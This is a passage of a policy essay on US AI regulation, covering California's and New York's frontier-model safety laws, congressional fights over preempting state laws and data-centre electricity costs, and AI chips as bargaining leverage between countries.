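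States give up tax revenue to attract data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption for them will cost the state about $2.65 billion over two years, according to state estimates reported by Virginia Business. In June 2026, after a fight over repealing the exemption, legislators kept it and imposed a new $1.2 billion tax on data centres over the same period, less than half the exemption's cost. Texas's exemption cost $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget period and is now projected to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–29, according to the Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026).

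Neither state has much to lose from safety rules, because data centres would keep paying property tax. Virginia has no leading frontier developer either, so if states with less to lose regulated first, it would have regulated before California.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt at an AI safety law was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and required developers to test them for safety (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed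 by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill also placed duties on companies that supplied computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

Much of the local industry fought SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), and the Chamber of Commerce urged a veto. So did several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, who then represented San Francisco. But current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter supporting the bill, alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Assembly, the legislature's lower house, passed it by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

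Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies before it criticizes the bill. His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted rules to depend on how people use a model, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.

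California Compute, an advocacy site, argues that no bill can anticipate every risk, so the legislature could have started with the largest models and extended the law later. Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's objection that the bill covered only the largest models is hard to take at face value, because the law he signed a year later also covers only the most advanced models.

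### What changed by 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers to recommend a way to regulate frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 partly on their report. The bill left out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, new board and liability for harm, and concentrated on disclosure. Wiener's office presented it as writing into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, to "establish a level playing field". Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

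California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the law lets developers and members of the public report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects employees who disclose dangers, and allows the attorney general to seek fines. The state's technology department recommends updates every year, but only the legislature can make them.

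New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had acted. That version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the new version on March 27, 2026.

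New York's rewritten RAISE Act adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same published plans and reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). But New York's regulator is tougher, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write detailed rules without going back to the legislature (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Developers will also have to report serious incidents much faster than in California.

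| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Safety plan | Send to attorney general | Publish | Publish |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
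| Enforcement | Attorney general could sue over harm or imminent threats | Fines up to $1 million per violation | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Overseer | New Board of Frontier Models | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator |

Neither law requires developers to hire independent auditors, although they must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments.

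### The threat to leave

A state that relies on a few companies for revenue might seem likely to give in when they threaten to leave. OpenAI warned Wiener in a letter that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. If a tenth of the stock pay behind that $14 billion moved out of state, California would lose $1.4 billion a year.

A company cannot escape a state's AI safety law by moving away. New York's act applies to Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco because they offer their models to New Yorkers. If OpenAI moved to Austin, it would still have to comply with California's and New York's laws unless it stopped serving the two states' 59 million residents. It would pay for the move, lose staff who didn't want to go, and save almost nothing on compliance. Threatening to leave makes more sense against a tax on employees' pay, which a move can avoid.

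Companies do sometimes move their headquarters out of a state, but the state can lose less than expected. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move SpaceX's headquarters to Texas, blaming a California law on gender identity in schools. In May 2026 the California Department of Finance still listed SpaceX, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among companies with large workforces in California. The state taxes the income of people who work there, so moving a head office costs it little if the engineers stay. A company could more plausibly threaten to put new jobs elsewhere, and legislators would have trouble proving afterwards that a safety law was the reason.

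Large states have an advantage in regulating AI. A company could stop offering a model in Wyoming at little cost, but California has 12% of the country's people and New York about 6%. Both also have full-time legislatures with professional staff, who are better able to write a technical bill. New York could assign oversight to a regulator with long experience of complicated companies.

### Why the rest of the state mattered more

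Most Californians share in AI's gains only through the state budget. The rule in the earlier example costs the industry $10 billion a year and prevents $13.05 billion of harm, a benefit of about $39 per American. Suppose the whole cost falls on companies, staff and shareholders in California, and the state would have taxed all of that lost income at its top rate of 13.3%. The state then loses $1.33 billion a year in revenue, or $34 per resident. Most Californians are still about $5 better off with the rule, even though the state's economy as a whole loses heavily.

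This argument depends on residents noticing an invisible benefit, while a cut to a health programme is obvious. It also counts only tax revenue, although a shrinking industry would hurt restaurants and landlords too. Even so, the simple prediction treated a place as though it voted like a single shareholder, when a governor answers to voters whose stake in AI companies is small.

Divisions within the AI industry also helped, because a united industry could have argued against regulation more easily. Companies that already published safety plans had little to lose from a law that made their rivals do the same, and the employees who signed the letter for SB 1047 gave politicians local experts to cite. Both sides later spent money on campaigns, as in Alex Bores's race in Manhattan.

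### States that don't fit

Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in 15 states in 2025, but by the end of that year only two of them, California and New York, had passed a law on catastrophic risk. Party control was therefore not enough by itself. Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, had not passed such a law, and neither had Massachusetts, another research hub. If expertise or sympathetic staff were enough to make hubs regulate, both states should have acted early.

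California and New York are the two most populous of the 15 states. If every pair of those states had been equally likely to go first, the chance of getting this pair would be one in 105. That favours explanations based on size, but with only two cases it is easy to find a trait they share.

States with less AI industry had also been regulating AI, but with different aims. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Texas, under Republican control, passed one in 2025 that bans systems built for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide. Most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips. Legislators everywhere hear from constituents whose job applications were rejected by software, but those in Sacramento also hear from people who build frontier models. Being close to the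 AI industry may therefore have affected which dangers legislators addressed more than whether they regulated AI at all.

Virginia is the hardest case to reconcile with the simple prediction. In March 2025 its Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's, arguing that it would harm job creation and investment. State leaders can apparently worry about losing AI gains even when those gains are mostly data centers that the bill would not affect. In Utah, the White House pressed legislator Doug Fiefia to drop his bill, which suggests that Republican legislators also face pressure from their party's national leaders.

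### Whether AI money weakened the laws

Hub states acted first, but critics can still argue that dependence on the industry made the laws weak, and the sequence of events gives them a good case. California dropped liability, the shutdown requirement and the new board, and mostly kept what the leading companies had already promised to do. In the title of its release on SB 53, the California Governor's Office presented the law as advancing the state's AI industry. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, but after California had its law, New York's governor insisted on cutting the bill back to California's model. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value when it went public.

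Dependence on AI revenue cannot explain everything, though. Stock pay at technology companies supplied about 10% of California's income tax withholding in the first half of 2024 and about the same share in 2025, so the state relied on the industry about as much when Newsom signed a safety law as when he vetoed one. New York gets no comparable revenue from frontier developers, yet its governor weakened the state's bill in much the same way. Lobbying and a desire for matching rules in both states could have produced the same result without any worry about tax revenue.

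California has also sought more tax revenue from the industry. In May 2026 Newsom proposed a permanent limit on business tax credits, which the Department of Finance expected to raise $850 million in the first year, and a sales tax on software, which it expected to raise $450 million. In November voters made the state's highest income tax rates permanent. These measures also affect many other companies and high earners, but a government too afraid of the AI industry to regulate it would be unlikely to propose them.

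Tax revenue from AI probably limits how strict a state's safety law can be. A law would have to cut the value of stock pay by about 7% to cost California $1 billion a year. Requiring a company to publish a plan won't do that, but banning the release of its next model might. SB 1047's liability and shutdown rules came closer to threatening such a loss, as did New York's original ban on releasing dangerous models, but neither became binding.

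## Congress: federal override, data-centre bills and safety bills

California and New York can enforce their AI safety laws only as long as Congress does not override them. Since 2025, members of Congress have argued over whether to override such laws, who should pay for the power that data centres use, and whether Congress should regulate frontier developers itself. The best-known votes on these questions ended 99 to 1, 417 to 3 and 57 to 43. It is hard to tell from these votes whether members from AI hubs vote differently, because two were nearly unanimous and the third followed party lines.

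### The fight over state AI laws

The federal override came closest to passing in the 2025 budget bill, which also cut the clean energy credits. The version the House passed by 215 votes to 214 that May would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was there and would have voted against the bill because of it, which would have been enough to defeat it.

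In the Senate, the ban had to be connected to the federal budget, so Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, made compliance with it a condition of new federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the ban because they wanted to keep the power to protect their residents.

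Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the Senate's removal of the proposed ban on state AI laws. Nashville's music business depends on singers' control over their own voices, and in 2024 Tennessee had passed a law against imitating them with AI without permission. Blackburn first agreed a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. A day later she abandoned it, saying it still left technology companies free to exploit children, artists and conservatives. She then moved to strike the whole ban, with the support of Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, home of Microsoft and Amazon. On July 1, 2025 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep the ban.

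That tally exaggerates the opposition, and the number of Republicans who really objected to the ban may have been small. Republicans had 53 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so they could lose three senators but not four. Once Blackburn and a few others had made the ban impossible to pass, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it, and even Cruz voted to strike it.

Blackburn's part fits the idea that senators defend a local industry, but the industry was music. Nashville's singers could have lost the protection of a state law under the override. Tennessee also has one of the world's largest AI data centres, which xAI built in Memphis, but that site did not need an override to keep running. Cruz's part fits the idea less well, because the ban he was pushing threatened a state AI law that Texas's governor, a fellow Republican, had signed that June.

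California's members of Congress face conflicting local interests. Several companies in the state want one set of national rules, but a federal override would probably cancel the laws that the state legislature has written. A member from an AI hub could therefore take either side, even if they care only about local interests.

House Republican leaders tried to add an override to the annual defence bill later in 2025 and gave up in early December. On December 11 President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from those states. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, pointed out that an executive order cannot cancel a state law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's safety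 law later that month.

The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a national law, and told them to leave most state rules on child safety and data centres in place. Republican states had been passing laws on both. The order gave no such instruction about rules on catastrophic risk, which only California and New York had passed. Blackburn soon published an outline of a national AI law with federal protection for voices and likenesses. She seems to have objected more to the terms of the override than to the idea of one.

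In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that again asked Congress to override state laws. The framework also included the president's deal with technology companies to protect households from higher electricity costs (Tran 2026, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*). The electricity promise works like a side payment, since most voters have no reason to want an override but most pay a power bill. Congress did not pass the override but took up the electricity promise as a separate bill.

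### One electricity bill in two chambers

Democrats had already proposed something similar. In January 2026 Mike Levin of California introduced the *Stopping Hikes In Electricity from Large Load Demands Act* (2026), which Kathy Castor of Florida co-sponsored. In June Castor and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) in the House. In July Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a Senate bill with the same name and purpose.

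The Senate never voted on Husted's own text, though news reports often describe the failed measure as his. He spent September trying to get the Senate to pass the House's bill, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

The House bill would have added a standard to the list in a 1978 law that state electricity regulators must consider. Under the new standard, a utility's rates for a very large customer would have to recover what the House Committee on Energy and Commerce called the "full, incremental cost" of serving it. Incremental cost is the cost that the customer adds. If a utility would have spent $200 million on its grid anyway and a data centre raises that to $500 million, the data centre owes $300 million.

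The committee approved the bill by 52 votes to none on July 21, despite the data centre industry's opposition to late changes (Davidson 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). It had narrowed the bill to data centres that can draw at least 100 megawatts at one site, as btw.media reported. On September 16 the full House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3, after weeks of debate among Republicans (Portuondo and Davidson 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*).

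Geography helps to explain the near-unanimity. Electricity costs spread across the grid, so people pay for data centres far from where they live. The independent monitor of the Mid-Atlantic grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's price increases to demand from data centres. Tran puts this at $300 to $400 per household. Some analysts blame part of the rise on the way the grid operator forecasts supply and demand, so the amount caused by data centres may be lower. Still, people in a district with no data centres can object to high electricity prices, and their representative has nothing to lose by voting for a bill that promises to deal with the problem.

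The same bill split the Senate largely along party lines. Husted asked for unanimous consent on September 17, the day after the House vote, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected. Heinrich offered his own bill, which would have required large power users to pay for the grid infrastructure they need, and Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, objected to that (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026). On September 30 the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take up the House bill, three votes short of the 60 it needed. All the Republicans voted to go ahead (Jones, *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*, 2026), as did four Democrats.

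Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless". It would have required state regulators to start considering the standard within a year and finish within two, but they could then have rejected it. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, agreed that data centres should pay for grid upgrades but said the bill did nothing to make them pay (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*).

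The criticism is accurate, but it leaves out why the bill took that form. Under current law, Congress cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates (Gold 2026, *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*). A binding law could instead put the duty on the companies, as Heinrich's bill would have done. Many states were also acting on their own, and the research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in state electricity rates (Howland 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

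John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of blocking the bill to deny his party a win before the election. The timing gave his accusation some support. Nearly all House Democrats had just voted for the same text, and Evans and Husted, who both lost in November, were defending seats that forecasters rated as toss-ups. But Republicans had their own reasons to want a bill that looked firm and required little. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reported that many of its Republican co-sponsors were also in competitive races.

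Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a House Democrat from New York City, introduced a stricter bill that would have imposed a national moratorium on new data centres. It never came close to passing. On this issue too, the most radical sponsors represented places where few large sites are planned.

### Safety bills and their sponsors

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and industry leaders called for slower development (Tuquero 2026, *How Congress approaches AI regulation in proposed bills*). Speaker Mike Johnson promised a White House meeting with AI executives. Gold writes that when reporters asked House Republicans what they would do about the danger, some pointed to the electricity bill, which has nothing to do with safety.

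Congress had dozens of AI bills before it, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The best-known bipartisan proposal for testing was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

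Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Austin, Texas, went much further that September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems that show listed warning signs. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the list of warning signs is broad enough to cover AI that people already use.

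Missouri, Connecticut and Vermont have no frontier developer, but this is only weak evidence that places without AI gains favour safety rules. The same is true of more than 40 states, so senators picked at random would mostly come from such places too, and most senators from those states have sponsored no such legislation. Hawley's record explains his position better than Missouri's economy does, because he was attacking technology companies over privacy and monopoly long before frontier AI existed. Casar represents one of the larger technology centres outside California, and Ro Khanna, who proposed a federal regulator, represents Silicon Valley.

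The main obstacle in 2026 was that lawmakers disagreed about what to do. Democrats generally wanted heavier rules than Republicans, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that views varied widely within each party. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) also reported little agreement among lawmakers, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Republicans who might have wanted a testing law therefore faced a probable veto.

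### Scoring members on their words

With so few votes, journalists and researchers have tried to infer members' positions from their other activity. Newsweek's scorecard covers 537 members and draws on their votes, statements and sponsored bills (*Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026)). On its five-point scale, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The parties were closer on national security, where Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9.

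Two parties can have similar average scores even if their members' views are spread differently. A party in which half the members scored 1 and half scored 5 would have the same average as one in which everybody scored 3. The categories also combine positions that lead to different votes. A high score on national security goes with wanting to compete hard with China, but a member who wants that can favour either strict testing of American models or none at all. Votes are also an imperfect guide to members' views. House Democrats voted for the electricity bill in September and most Senate Democrats voted against taking it up two weeks later, though their views on data centres did not differ much.

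NOTUS, a news site that covers Congress, tried the same exercise and found more division. For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a reporter had enough material to classify 256 members' attitudes as positive, negative or mixed, then wrote to every member to check. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. The results were strikingly partisan, though the reporter calls the method "inherently subjective". Both findings can be right, because a single overall attitude to AI may reflect the fight over data centres, which Newsweek scored separately.

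*What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) found in January that roughly 20 members of Congress took the prospect of human-level AI seriously. In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The two counts used different criteria, which explains part of the rise from roughly 20 to 162, but the alarm in September must also account for some of it. Amram had the AI model Claude grade the members, then checked its grades for almost all the senators and fewer of the House members.

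If those grades are roughly right, concern about catastrophic risk extends well beyond the hubs, since the 42 senators must come from at least 21 states. But they are 18 short of the 60 needed to end debate, and the 120 House members are 98 short of a majority. Voicing concern is also a much weaker commitment than voting for compulsory testing.

### Do members from AI hubs break with their party?

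The Senate's vote on the electricity bill allows a simple check, because all 100 senators voted and only four of them left their party.

| Senators | AI interests at home | Vote to take up the bill | With their party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and Schiff (Democrats, California) | Most frontier developers | No | Yes |
| Schumer and Gillibrand (Democrats, New York) | AI investors | No | Yes |
| Cantwell and Murray (Democrats, Washington) | Microsoft and Amazon | No | Yes |
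| Warren and Markey (Democrats, Massachusetts) | AI research | No | Yes |
| Warner and Kaine (Democrats, Virginia) | Most data centres of any state | No | Yes |
| Cruz and Cornyn (Republicans, Texas) | Data centres, SpaceX | Yes | Yes |
| Ossoff and Warnock (Democrats, Georgia) | Data centres | Yes | No |
| Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire) | No major hub | Yes | No |
| Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) | No major hub | Yes | No |

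None of the ten Democrats from the five hub or host states at the top of the table broke ranks, but this is weak evidence that they were less likely to do so than other Democrats. Four of the 47 members of the Democratic caucus broke ranks, and if all 47 had been equally likely to do so, there would have been a 37% chance that none of the ten was among the four.

Both of Georgia's senators were among the four. They knew how angry their voters were about power costs, because Democrats had won two seats on the state's utility commission in 2025 by more than 25 points after campaigning largely on that issue. Ossoff also faced re-election in November. But the Georgia result is only suggestive, since four senators picked at random would include both senators from some state about 12% of the time. Virginia's senators, whose state has far more data centres, voted the other way.

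Most Democrats wanted a tougher bill, so the hub senators were hardly defending the industry by voting no. Adam Schiff of California had sponsored his own bill, the *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026*, which would require federal regulators to write rules for connecting very large power users to the grid.

The best example of hub members protecting AI firms involves a state bill. In August 2024 Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of San Jose, joined six other House Democrats from California in urging Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill. Most Democrats in the state Assembly voted for it later that month. The eight members objected to the bill's details and said that safety rules belonged at the federal level. That position can be sincere, but it also helps AI companies as long as Congress passes nothing. Khanna has since backed a federal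 regulator, which suggests he was sincere. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, joins them in the House in January.

### What a proper study would need

A roll-call study of AI would follow the research on trade with China and compare members of the same party and similar ideology whose districts have different stakes. It needs votes that split a party. The 417–3 vote is too lopsided to use, and the 57–43 vote mostly reflected what each side's leaders wanted before an election. Researchers would learn much more from a vote on a separate testing bill with no tax cuts or electricity rates attached.

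One such vote would not be enough. In the votes on trade with China, moving from a lightly to a heavily exposed district changed a member's chance of supporting a bill by about 4 percentage points. Suppose the effect of AI interests is the same size and researchers compare the more exposed half of the House with the less exposed half. On a vote that splits the House evenly, the standard error of the difference between the halves, which measures how far chance alone tends to move it, is

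√(0.25/217 + 0.25/217) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points

That is larger than the effect itself. An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect requires a standard error of about 1.4 points, which would take about eleven independent votes of this kind. Controlling for party and ideology would remove some of the noise, but the same members vote in much the same way each time, so eleven votes in one Congress contain less information than eleven independent votes would.

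Researchers would also need separate measures of AI firms and wages, of data centres, and of exposure to job loss, because a district can have a lot of one and none of the others. The measures should predate the debate, in case companies put new sites where the local member is friendly. Even then, no statistical method could fully separate the effect of AI wealth from that of Bay Area politics, because the few districts with a large share of frontier developers are nearly all Democratic and nearly all around San Francisco Bay. Votes in state legislatures would help, because more states are considering safety bills and each has its own richer and poorer districts.

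Leaders can also keep a bill from reaching the floor, and roll-call records would not show this. When members get no chance to vote, co-sponsor lists, committee amendments and letters such as the one about SB 1047 partly show what they want.

### What people expect of the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and some writers on AI policy expect them to act. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the new Congress could set a federal standard, toughen oversight and work more closely with Europe, but they expect the patchwork of state laws to remain. They also read the $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares just after the election as a sign that investors expect a change. Amram thinks some action in 2027 is achievable, especially if an AI accident frightens the public.

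The sponsors of the strictest bill have narrowed their demands a little. In November, according to Reason, Casar named a ban on AI systems that build better AI systems as a priority for the new Congress, which is narrower than the ban he and Sanders had proposed two months earlier. Who leads the Senate Democrats may matter as much as any bill. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who has said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity", was challenging Schumer for the post. Amram gives Van Hollen the top grade for taking the danger seriously and Schumer the second-highest.

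Trump can veto any bill the Democrats pass. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of the Senate and 290 votes in the House, where the roughly 259 Democrats would need about 31 Republicans even if they all voted together. Democrats would probably find it easier to make a deal with him. Trump has wanted to cancel state AI laws since 2025, and some supporters of safety rules would accept that in return for a strong national law. California's members would then have to decide whether to give up their state's law to get it.

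## Compute as a bargaining tool between countries

Any AI law Congress passes will mainly bind companies that do business in the United States. Recent American presidents have relied on access to compute to influence other governments, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and own most of the data centres that use them. Since 2025 Washington has offered chips to some countries, refused them to others and changed its terms several times. In return for chips, it has asked for security, investment and money, but rarely for tests of dangerous models.

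### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute that companies have installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI based these figures on customs records and domestic production. The Carnegie Endowment similarly put almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States in May 2025.

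Another dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, counts chips by the company that controls them, wherever the chips are. By this count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The two figures are close partly by coincidence. The first covers every chip in the United States, including those owned by smaller American firms and foreign firms, while the second covers only five companies but includes their data centres in other countries. The ownership data also leave out smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's compute by Epoch AI's median estimate. Neither figure shows who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia.

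| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by location, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% for five companies | not comparable, because smuggled chips are left out |
| Large cloud sites with AI chips, out of 132 (Oxford) | 26 | 22 |
| Operators of data centre projects outside the US, by investment value (Richardson and colleagues) | 48% | 5% |

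The third row comes from a census in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of Oxford and Aalto universities. The paper separates three questions that governments tend to conflate: how much compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own it, and which country's companies designed the chips. The census covers nine large cloud providers and counts each site once, whatever its size, which is why the United States has only a fifth of the sites.

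The census is more useful for showing which countries have none of these sites. Only 33 countries have any, and nine of those have hardware suited only to running models, not training them, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil is the only South American country with a site, and South Africa is the only African one. If sovereignty requires a domestically owned site within the country, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify. Smaller local providers outside the census may add a little capacity.

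Building data centres at home doesn't free a country from foreign control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment, and 56% among projects meant for AI. If the United States has 72% of the world's compute, and American firms run nearly all of that and about 48% of the rest, American law has some claim on roughly 85% of the total. The estimate is rough because the project data stop in 2024 and more than a third of the investment had no identifiable operator.

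### The narrow points of the supply chain

Making AI chips depends on companies in several countries, and a few companies dominate some of the steps. Nvidia, in California, designs chips that supply over 60% of the world's AI compute. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC relies on lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that the most advanced chips need. The chips also need fast memory, much of it from SK Hynix in South Korea.

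Each of these companies answers to a different government, so a chip designer in California may depend on rules from Washington, The Hague and Beijing, as Kazamuki Markets' *How chip export controls travel through the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) explains. The United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, which lets it restrict what a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer.

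China also controls part of the chip supply chain, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and chip-making equipment. In October 2025 it announced tighter controls on exporting them. The following month it suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended US export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption in the supply of semiconductors.

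Smaller countries also hold positions in the AI supply chain, though their governments do not always notice them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits the chain into 137 elements and compares them with 117 policy documents. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of these is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one element, while four are produced in Vietnam. A third of the elements appear in none of the documents. A government that overlooks what its own factories supply is unlikely to use it in bargaining.

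New factories will not end the dependence soon. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, but in October 2026 ASML was forecasting supply restrictions and SK Hynix was negotiating licences for its equipment in China (Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026)).

### What each side could get elsewhere

A country's share of compute says little about its bargaining power until we know what the other side would do without a deal. Economists call that fallback the outside option. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that a few plausible conditions on a bargain, such as leaving no value unclaimed and treating identical parties identically, lead to a single way of dividing it. Suppose a deal is worth S in total, the supplier's outside option is d₁ and the buyer's is d₂. The supplier's share x is the one that makes the following product as large as possible:

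(x − d₁)(S − x − d₂)

The solution is

x = d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2

Each party receives what it could have had anyway, and they split the remaining gain equally.

Suppose a country with chips can supply a country without them in a deal worth 100. The supplier could sell the chips to someone else for 60, and the buyer could get 10 by using old hardware. The gain from agreeing is 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. If they split it equally, the supplier gets 60 + 15 = 75 and the buyer gets 10 + 15 = 25. If a rival supplier then offers the buyer something worth 30, the gain shrinks to 10 and the split becomes 65 to 35. The buyer has gained 10 without buying anything from the rival. If the rival's offer were worth more than 40, the two countries would gain nothing from a deal.

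The supplier's leverage alone does not put a safety rule in the deal. Suppose the supplier could require audits of any large model trained on the chips, and the audits would cost the buyer 12. If the supplier values the audits at 20, the deal is now worth 108 and the split is 79 to 29. Both sides do better, because the supplier in effect pays for the audits through a lower price. If the supplier values them at only 5, the deal is worth 93 and each side would be 3.5 worse off than without the audits, so neither would propose them.

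That calculation assumes one party sets both the price and the conditions, but in practice Nvidia sets the price and Washington sets the conditions. If the price is already fixed, the buyer in the first example will accept conditions that cost it up to 15, or up to 5 after the rival arrives.

There is some evidence that rivalry between the United States and China helps countries that buy compute. In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) mapped the data centres of the three largest American and three largest Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. Countries hosted more of a power's data centres if they imported more from it, and far fewer if they had a history of conflict with it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern depends more on third countries choosing suppliers for their own security than on the great powers choosing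 for them. They conclude that these countries have a freedom they lacked when there was only one supplier. However, data from a single month cannot prove who made the choice.

### Five sets of terms

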